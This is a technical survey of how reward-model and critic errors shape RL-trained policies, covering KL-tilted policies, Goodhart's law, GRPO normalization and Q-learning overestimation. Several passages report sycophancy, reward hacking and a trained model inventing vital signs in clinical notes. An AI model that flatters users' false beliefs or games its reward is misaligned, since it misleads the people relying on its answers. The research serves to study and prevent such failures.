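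Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a rule that explains the turning point. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy. The proxy's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls. The average true reward rises while it is positively correlated with the proxy and falls once the correlation turns negative. In the example, the correlation is 0.56 under the starting policy and reaches zero at β ≈ 0.41, where the average true reward peaks. Experiments that measure overoptimization often find the same rise and fall.

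A check on the starting policy's answers would therefore have shown a reward model that was right 98% of the time and clearly correlated with the true reward. Making the bad answer rarer in the starting policy lowers its odds after training, but only in proportion. If the third answer had started at 0.0002 instead of 0.02, it would make up 2.6% of answers at β = 0.1 instead of 73%. Lowering β to about 0.046 would again make the third answer nearly three times as common as the second.

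### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real prompts have far too many possible answers to list, so it is more useful to ask what happens to a type of answer. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did conspicuously in 2025. Suppose a share p of the starting policy's answers are sycophantic. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers and m₀ the average over the rest. Then

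new share = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Training multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by m₁/m₀, so sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The same condition applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

When optimization is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so sycophancy grows if sycophantic answers have a higher mean reward than other answers. When optimization is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can determine whether sycophancy grows.

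The two conditions can give opposite predictions. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, every sycophantic answer scores 1, while corrective answers usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. Suppose that 5% of the corrective answers score 3, and that half of all answers are sycophantic at the start. The mean reward is 1 for sycophantic answers and 0.15 for corrective ones. At β = 1, the sycophantic share rises to 58%. At β = 0.5, it falls to 26% because the few high-scoring corrections now outweigh the sycophantic answers. More generally, a behaviour with a low average score can grow under strong optimization if a few instances score very high.

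The paper traces the gap in mean rewards to the annotators' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices correctly and there is enough data, the gap equals the average log-odds that an annotator prefers a sycophantic answer to a corrective one. This average can be negative even when annotators prefer the sycophantic answer in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of sycophantic answers beat a correction 62% of the time, while the other 10% win only 0.7% of the time. Annotators then prefer sycophantic answers in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.05, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the gap in the fitted rewards. The paper constructs a case where the average is +0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

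In principle, developers could cancel the growth by subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every sycophantic answer. In the example with rare excellent corrections, this penalty is 0.33 at β = 1, much less than the gap of 0.85 between the mean rewards. But applying the penalty requires a sycophancy detector, which is another learned score that training can exploit.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but it depends only on the rank of each answer's score, not its size. If U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than an answer y, selection multiplies the probability of y by N·U^(N−1), assuming no ties. No answer can therefore become more than N times as common. In the three-answer example, selection returns the third answer whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens 18% of the time at N = 10 and 87% at N = 100. Raising the reward model's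 score for the third answer from 1.2 to 12 would leave these figures unchanged, but it would raise the tilted policy's probability of producing that answer from 3.5% to 99.9% at β = 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicts how best-of-N selection affects sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled N answers to each prompt from a different language model, without those instructions, and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased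 on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

The result supports the prediction about direction, though the test was fairly easy to pass. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, for example by making the agreeing ones sound more confident, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Best-of-N selection depends on the top of the ranking, so the mean gap's success in predicting direction suggests that the means and tails mostly differed in the same direction on these prompts, which may not be true elsewhere.

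### Small errors everywhere, large errors in rare places

Critics can guide a tilted policy in the same way as reward models, with Q(s,a) in place of r(y). *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error in the policy when the critic is within ε of the true Q-value for every action at a state. Each weight e^(Q/β) is then wrong by a factor of at most e^(ε/β), and so is the normalizing constant Z, so the probability of any action is wrong by a factor of at most e^(2ε/β). The KL divergence between the policies from the true and learned critics is therefore at most 2ε/β. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, is at most ½(e^(2ε/β) − 1).

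The paper calls this the exponential amplification of critic errors. The lemma gives an upper bound on total variation, which can never exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when ε = 0.55β, so it places no further limit on total variation for larger errors. An action's odds, however, can grow exponentially with ε/β. In the worst case, the critic overrates one action by ε and underrates all the others by ε, which multiplies that action's odds by e^(2ε/β). With ε = 0.1β, no action's probability can change by more than about 5 percentage points. With ε = β, an action's probability can rise from 27% to 73%. With ε = 5β, the policy can take an action 96% of the time when it should take it 0.1% of the time.

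The effect of a critic's error therefore depends on its size relative to β. A small β lets the policy benefit from an accurate critic but exposes it to an inaccurate one. Dong and colleagues argue that no fixed value handles both situations, and they adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence within a chosen limit. In one of their tests, which required a simulated robot arm to pick up a can, an existing method with a fixed penalty, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching, fell from over 80% success to almost none, while the adaptive version remained stable. The collapse fits the lemma but does not show that the lemma's mechanism caused it, because the fixed-penalty method follows the critic's gradient, which can be badly wrong even where the critic's values are nearly right, and its training loss exceeded 10²⁰.

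The lemma also requires the error to be small for every action, but developers can usually measure only the average error on a sample of answers from the starting policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an average can guarantee little. In the paper's example, good answers have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge scores the bad ones above the good ones.

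Suppose the judge scores bad answers +1 and good ones 0, and 1% of the starting policy's answers are bad. The judge's mean squared error is then 0.04, but 60% of the tilted policy's answers are bad at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1. If only one in a million of the starting policy's answers is bad, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004, but most of the tilted policy's answers are still bad once β is below about 0.072. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee a safe policy at every β unless the error is zero.

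For a fixed β and scores within a fixed range, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But the maximum allowable error shrinks exponentially as β falls. In this example at β = 0.1, fewer than one in two million answers would have to be bad before training for bad answers to stay below 1% afterward.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound. The policy's loss, counting both true reward and the KL penalty, is at most

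(C/2β) × (variance of the reward error)

The variance is over the answers used to check the reward model. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a tilted policy to its probability in that check. The tilted policies include those for the true reward, the learned reward and every blend of the two. C plays the same role as the concentrability coefficients in the bounds for greedy policies.

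In the three-answer example, the error has a variance of 0.024 when checked on answers from the starting policy. At β = 1, C is 1.7 and the bound is 0.021, close to the real loss of 0.015. At β = 0.1, C is 36 and the bound is 4.3, compared with a real loss of 0.67. The bound is informative as long as the policy stays near its starting point.

Their experiment on sycophancy reproduces the problem with a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The researchers considered only the correct answer and the user's answer, which let them calculate the tilted policy exactly, with no errors from training. The model initially preferred the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards a judge that rewarded agreement, at β = 0.25, raised this to 37.7%. Confidence on 97% of answers was clearly not enough to prevent this increase, although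 Shapira and colleagues had noted that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting policy is confident of the right answer.

The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the correct one for a limited number of answers. After 256 such labels on answers sampled from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all the labels went to correct answers. The error rate fell to 2.1% with 256 labels on answers sampled from a distribution that gives more weight to answers that could become common under some plausible reward.

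In a second experiment, the researchers actually trained a small model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded completeness. They had an AI model rewrite the judge's instructions based on eight notes, which another AI model had labelled in place of physicians. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, but it fell to 1.0% when they came from the other distribution.

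### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the scores have had a limited range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores with unlimited range in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

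For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that instead produces answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

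This trick does not work with lighter tails. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), both versions require a KL divergence of about 10. Extreme answers are so rare under the starting policy that making them even slightly common is a large change.

With unbounded heavy-tailed scores, the constant Z in the formula for the tilted policy is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the tilted policy does not exist. But the theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that training might not find them, and that a bounded reward rules out this failure. A language model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards are always bounded. The result still matters in practice if the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

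The paper also shows that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. Independence helps because the tilted policy's weight, e^((true reward + error)/β), splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. When the two are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true rewards, so the policy has the same expected true reward as if the scores had been perfect, although it moves further from π₀ than it needed to.

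Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the three-answer example, where the only error falls on the worst answer. It also isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where the error is normally distributed for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all other answers. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre answers, so selecting for high scores never pushes the expected true reward much above 1.

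To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. This is evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-billion answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Since other researchers had observed overoptimization in reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that it usually comes from dependence between error and true reward.

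In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. The low-KL policies of Kwa and colleagues are an example of the weak form, since their true reward ends up about where it started. The outcome is worse in the three-answer example, where the true reward approaches 0.1 as β approaches 0, far below its initial value of 0.606.

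A different penalty can limit the growth in proxy reward for some heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the probability ratio and so rises sharply when a very rare answer becomes less rare. For the two policies that exploited the 1/t³ tail, the KL divergences are 0.15 and 0.0003, while the Rényi divergences of order 2 are about 11.5 and 18.4. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the growth in proxy reward for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. The proof does not cover power laws such as 1/t³, which are heavier still. Limiting the growth in proxy reward also does not ensure that the true reward improves.

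*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, without requiring light tails or independence. It assumes that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy is known. The bound is this correlation times the expected proxy reward, minus a term that grows with the chi-squared distance between the new policy and the starting policy. That distance is based on squared probability ratios, so it too rises steeply when rare answers become common. The subtracted term vanishes if the correlation is perfect. With a correlation like the 0.56 in the three-answer example, it can exceed the first term, in which case the bound does not rule out a fall in true reward.

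## Theory: which errors a policy gradient passes on

Some of a critic's errors cancel out on average in the policy gradient, however large they are. Errors in the reward do not cancel this way, but many have little effect until training has run for a long time.

### Why baseline errors cancel

Suppose training subtracts a baseline b(s) from the return, and b depends on the state but not on the action. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is b(s) times the average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions. That average is zero:

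Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can depend on anything sampled before the action, including all earlier states and actions.

In the left-or-right example, let the policy's one adjustable number be the log-odds of going left. At even odds, ∇ log π is +½ for left and −½ for right, so the expected gradient at s₀ is

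½ × ½ × (4.5 − b) − ½ × ½ × (2.9 − b) = 0.4

for every b. The noise does depend on b. With the correct baseline of 3.7, the gradient from a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.6. With a baseline of 13.7 it is about 5.2, and training needs about eleven times as many runs to estimate the gradient equally well.

This noise can be considerable. Around 2018, several groups were trying to reduce noise by letting the baseline depend on the action as well. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that, on simulated control tasks, the imperfect fit of ordinary value functions added much more variance than these baselines removed.

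### What bootstrapping changes

The cancellation covers generalized advantage estimation (GAE) only at λ = 1, because at lower λ the critic's values also stand in for some of the later rewards. Write the learned value as V(s) + e(s), where e is the critic's error. Each one-step surprise δₜ is then off by γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). Adding up the surprises with weights (γλ)ˡ and collecting terms gives

error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1−λ) [e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ e(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)² e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

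The first term depends only on the current state, so it cancels like any other baseline error. The bracketed term contains errors at states the program reaches after acting. If these errors are larger on average after one action than after another, the gradient passes the difference on to the policy.

In the example, a critic that put s₂ at 4 instead of 1 made a greedy policy switch to going right. The same critic has the following effect on a policy gradient, with the advantages averaged over runs:

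| λ | Estimated advantage of left | Estimated advantage of right | Expected gradient towards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | −0.665 | 0.366 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.275 |

If the critic also overrated s₀ by 10, both advantages would fall by 10 and the last column would stay the same.

A λ of 0.95 makes the error almost harmless only because the critic misjudges a single state. It does not suppress errors that persist across many states. Suppose instead that γ is 1 and that going right leads through n states, each overrated by 3. The estimated advantage of going right is then too high by 3(1 − 0.95ⁿ), which is 0.15 for one state, 1.9 for 20 and almost 3 for 100. At 15 states the error exceeds the true gap of 1.6, so the gradient points the wrong way.

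Even a constant error can cause bias if episodes vary in length. Suppose a critic overrates every unfinished answer by c, with γ = 1. The formula then reduces to −cλⁿ, where n is the number of unfinished states remaining. At λ = 0.95, the estimate is too low by c for a token that ends the answer, but by only 0.006c for a token followed by 100 unfinished states. This discourages the policy from stopping. At λ = 1, both errors are −c, and they cancel.

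Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that critics resist reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task well) because value estimates act only as a baseline. The estimates are strictly just a baseline only when λ = 1. When λ is lower, a policy can raise its estimated advantages by steering towards states that the critic overrates.

Schulman and colleagues got their best results for a simulated walking biped with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, accepting a little bias in return for less noise. They found the bias at λ = 0 too large. More data averages out noise but not bias, and bias can make training settle on a policy that isn't even locally optimal.

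### What the proof leaves out

The proof holds only on average, so a single batch can still push the policy in the wrong direction, and the next batch then comes from the changed policy.

It also assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the action being evaluated. This fails if developers fit the critic to a batch and then use it as the baseline for the same batch. If the batch contains only the run "left, up", a critic that fits it perfectly has V(s₀) = 9, so the λ = 1 advantage is 9 − 9 = 0. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by updating the policy with the old critic before fitting the new one.

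Clipping in proximal policy optimization (PPO) is another exception, because a baseline error can flip the sign of an advantage, which changes which updates PPO clips. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, looked for a resulting bias in a task where the correct policy was known. They found none, even with ten updates per batch and clipping when the probability ratio moved more than 0.001 from 1.

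Some training code also divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports this in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and in several open-source versions of PPO. The length depends on the tokens the policy chose, so the baseline no longer cancels out of the expected gradient. If the baseline is too high by e for every answer to a prompt, the error adds −e∇E[1/length] to the expected gradient, which pushes the policy towards longer answers.

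### The group average as a value estimate

GRPO has no critic, but the mean reward of its group of G answers is a rough Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. This mean includes the reward of the answer being judged. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that subtracting this mean gives exactly (G−1)/G times the advantage in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), whose baseline uses only the other answers and so satisfies the proof's condition. If two of four answers are right, each right answer's advantage is ½ instead of ⅔. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a small group therefore makes the gradient noisier and slightly smaller without changing its average direction.

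The group mean estimates the value at the start of the answer, so it becomes a worse estimate at later tokens. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one of its answers contains an unrecoverable error at token 200. The true value drops to 0 there, but the baseline stays at 0.5. Every token in the answer gets an advantage of −0.5, including the sound reasoning before the error and the tokens after it, which could no longer affect the result. Over many answers, the sound reasoning also appears in successful attempts and receives the correct credit.

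Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, call the group mean a biased estimate at later tokens. It is biased as an estimate of the value, but the expected gradient is still correct because the prompt's average reward doesn't depend on which token the model picks. They also bound how far the value can fall between the prompt and a later token, using the probability that the answer would already have ended. The bound can hold only as an average over partial answers, since one mistake can take the value from 0.5 to 0 long before any answer could end.

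Their remedy weights tokens by position, and it improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by about 3 points. But all the weighting schemes they tried beat GRPO, so the gain doesn't show that inaccurate values at later tokens were the problem.

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the remaining groups in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer. The average success rate in the mixed groups is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard problems and too much from easy ones.

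However, they acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased over all groups, and the expected gradient also averages over all groups. Discarding the uniform groups and sampling replacements would multiply this problem's expected update by 1/0.57, or about 1.76, without changing its direction, which gives the hard problem more weight, not less. Their correction, which boosts hard problems, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, though perhaps because the extra emphasis itself helped.

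### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's other step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, can change what the policy learns. With right-or-wrong rewards, in a group with R right answers and W wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of √(W/R) and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(R/W).

Training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards raises the average of p, the model's success rate on a prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, training with the division raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead. A small increase in p is then weighted by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO optimizes an increasing function of the success rate.

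Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the best policy for that prompt alone. But one model has to answer many prompts, and the division gives extra weight to those the model almost always or almost never gets right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and the division by response length.

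The extra weight also amplifies lucky guesses. In a group of 16, a lone right answer gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that such an answer may have involved no reasoning. If a model reasons its way to the right answer on 10% of attempts at a four-option question and guesses otherwise, 69% of its right answers are guesses. The underlying error is in the reward, which is the same for a lucky guess as for a reasoned answer.

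Wang and colleagues tested an alternative that gives every right answer the same advantage, regardless of the other answers in its group. On four benchmarks with few possible answers, it raised a small model's average score from 38.5 to 43.1. Dr. GRPO scored only 38.6, so removing the division alone had not helped. But the alternative also weights groups differently from Dr. GRPO, so it is hard to attribute the gain to guessing.

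Bereket and Leskovec provide clearer evidence that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does harm. They trained models to predict the probability of a random event, and the reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens 70% of the time, the best prediction is 0.7. Without the division, the expected group advantage is (G−1)/G times the true advantage, where G is the group size. The division rescales the rewards separately for each observed outcome, which distorts the balance between outcomes.

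Suppose all the predictions in a group are close to 0.7, and the event happens 70% of the time. When it happens, the higher predictions score better, and when it doesn't, the lower ones do. A higher prediction loses more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does, which normally keeps the prediction at 0.7. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Since 70% of the pushes are upward, the prediction keeps rising.

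In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO learned to predict the highest available probability, 0.99, for every event more likely than not, and the lowest, 0.01, for the others. Its average calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division and 0.005 for PPO. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments showed the same pattern, with errors of 0.292 for GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy hardly changed in either test, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

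### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

Reward errors depend on the answer, so no baseline removes them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which of them affect the policy during training, and how. In the simplest version of their model, each answer to a prompt has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. Training moves the logits by

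rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

An answer therefore gains ground quickly only if it is already fairly common and its score is above the current average. This leads to several kinds of error:

- Overrating a bad answer so much that it beats the best one is harmful, because the policy eventually learns to produce it.
- Giving a bad answer a middling score can also be harmful, because the policy may spend a long time on it before finding the best answer.
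- A wrong score below the starting policy's average is usually benign, because the answer loses probability anyway. The exception is when the underrated answer is the best one.
- A wrong score for a very rare answer is benign for a while, because its low probability keeps its logit from moving much.
- Underrating a mediocre answer can be beneficial, because it stops the policy from settling there.

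A mediocre answer can trap the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer has the larger advantage, 1.44 against 1.24, but the mediocre answer's logit grows 26 times as fast because the policy starts out 30 times as likely to produce it.

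As the policy comes to choose the mediocre answer most of the time, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the best answer's advantage shrinks to about 0.2. The best answer's probability also drops to about 0.04%. If time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, the best answer's probability takes roughly 15,000 units to reach 50%. It takes only about 35 units if the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1.

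Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the starting policy produces the best answer rarely enough. The reward error helps even though it reduces the variance of the starting policy's rewards, which usually slows learning. With correct rewards, the variance starts higher but drops sharply when the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

The proof uses exact gradients, infinitesimally small steps, a single prompt and no KL penalty. The main theorem also assumes that learning about one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others. This assumption fails for language models because similar answers share parameters. The paper shows that the trap gets worse, and may be permanent, if reinforcing the mediocre answer directly lowers the best answer's logit. If reinforcing it raises the best answer's logit instead, the trap can disappear, and rewarding the mediocre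 answer may even be necessary.

The researchers tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on prompts that set two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with half points but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met each requirement about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, the model learned both requirements with half points but not with the all-or-nothing reward, so the starting probabilities don't fully determine the outcome.

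### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also slow training even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose two answers are equally likely. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the logits change a fortieth as fast with the second model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers, raised to the power −⅓. A thousandfold lower variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the proxy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost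 every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different rewards to the answers one language model tends to produce and nearly equal rewards to another's, so no reward model is best for training every policy.

Like the analysis by Shang and colleagues, the proofs assume exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. The lower bound on training time holds for any language model that writes one token at a time, but the comparisons between reward models assume a separate logit for every answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would largely undo the slowdown in the two-answer example, because rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 end up as far apart as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

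In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO and treated a strong reward model as the "true" reward. They compared several trained reward models with a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together, to a variance of 0.11. The trained models ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained on the squeezed version.

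After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed one makes accuracy look worse. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and the true reward sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer training runs.

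### Rare errors over time

The claim that rare errors are benign is compatible with the earlier result that a KL-penalized policy can multiply the odds of an overrated answer exponentially. The exponential formula describes the policy at the end of training, while Shang and colleagues describe how the policy changes during training.

Suppose an ordinary answer scores 0 and a bad answer wrongly scores 1, with a separate logit for each. The table shows how long the bad answer takes to reach 50% without a KL penalty, and the penalty strength β at which it makes up 50% of the final policy's answers:

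| Starting probability of the bad answer | Training time to reach 50% | β at which the final policy gives it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001% | about 500,000 | 0.07 |

Making the bad answer a thousand times rarer, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, multiplies the training time by a thousand but only halves the β needed to protect against it. Rarity therefore protects well in a short run but poorly if training continues until the policy reaches its optimum.

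The formal guarantee for rare errors is much weaker than these times suggest. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy up to time T if the misjudged answers are rare enough at the start. But when each answer has its own logit, the allowed starting probability of those answers shrinks like e^(−10T). With errors of at most 1 point, keeping the two policies within 1 percentage point of each other up to T = 1 requires a starting probability below about one in a million. For T = 2, the limit is about one in 25 billion.

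Real training can also amplify a rare error faster than the table shows. If a group of 16 answers contains one overrated answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that answer's advantage about four times as large. A rare answer can also become more likely without being sampled if it shares parameters with a common answer that scores well.

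## Experiments in games and simulated robots: the upward bias from taking a maximum

Q-learning's targets use the highest action-value estimate at the next state, which is usually too high even when each estimate is right on average. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) worked out how large this overestimation should be, more than twenty years before anyone measured it in deep networks playing Atari games.

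### The predicted size of the bias

Suppose n actions at a state have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Write each error as 2εu − ε, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of the n values of u is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n+1). On average, the highest estimate is therefore too high by

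2εn/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

With five actions and ε = 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.1 × 4/6, or about 0.067. The Bellman update multiplies this error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 the training target is about 0.066 too high. With 20 actions, the highest estimate would be about 0.09 too high.

The upward bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If the best action's true value exceeds every other by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest possible error, that action always has the highest estimate, and taking the maximum adds no bias because its errors average zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where several movements are often about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good.

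Bootstrapping adds up the bias from many states. If every state has tied actions and the same bias b, then b = γ(b + 0.067). At γ = 0.99, b is 6.6, a hundred times the bias from one update.

Overestimation harms a greedy policy only when it raises some action values more than others. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and no other reward. The action that enters the goal has a value of exactly 1, because it doesn't depend on any later estimate. An action one step earlier should be worth γ, but the bias makes it γ × 1.067, which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/1.067, or about 0.94. At γ = 0.9 the earlier action's value is 0.96, so entering the goal still looks better. At γ = 0.95 it is 1.013, so being one step further from the goal looks better than entering it.

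A low γ is also a problem, because it makes the true values of steps far from the goal almost equal. On a 60-step path, the values of neighbouring steps near the start differ by only about 0.006, even at the γ that separates them most (about 0.983). Thrun and Schwartz calculate that with five actions, Q-learning should fail on such a path unless ε is below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. This limit assumes that the actions tie at the point where the error enters and that the program has already learned the rest of the path correctly.

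They tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to a goal. It had five actions and received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. With the best of six ways of representing the value function, the robot learned at moderate discount factors but failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the worse representations, the estimates often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

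The inflated estimates are direct evidence of the bias. The failure at γ = 0.98 fits the theory, but long horizons also make learning harder for other reasons, and the experiment had no comparison without the bias. Thrun and Schwartz also suggested remedies, including training the critic to give low values where it has little data. Later researchers developed that idea under the name "pessimism".

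### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The bias arises because the same numbers choose the action and supply its value. An estimate that comes out highest because of a lucky error brings that error into the target. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the two jobs by learning two value functions, A and B, from separate experience. To update A, the program finds the action that A ranks highest at the next state and uses B's value for it:

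target for Q_A(s,a) = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, ·)

The roles swap when it updates B. In the five-action example, A's highest estimate is still 0.067 too high on average. But B's error for that action did not affect the choice, so it averages zero.

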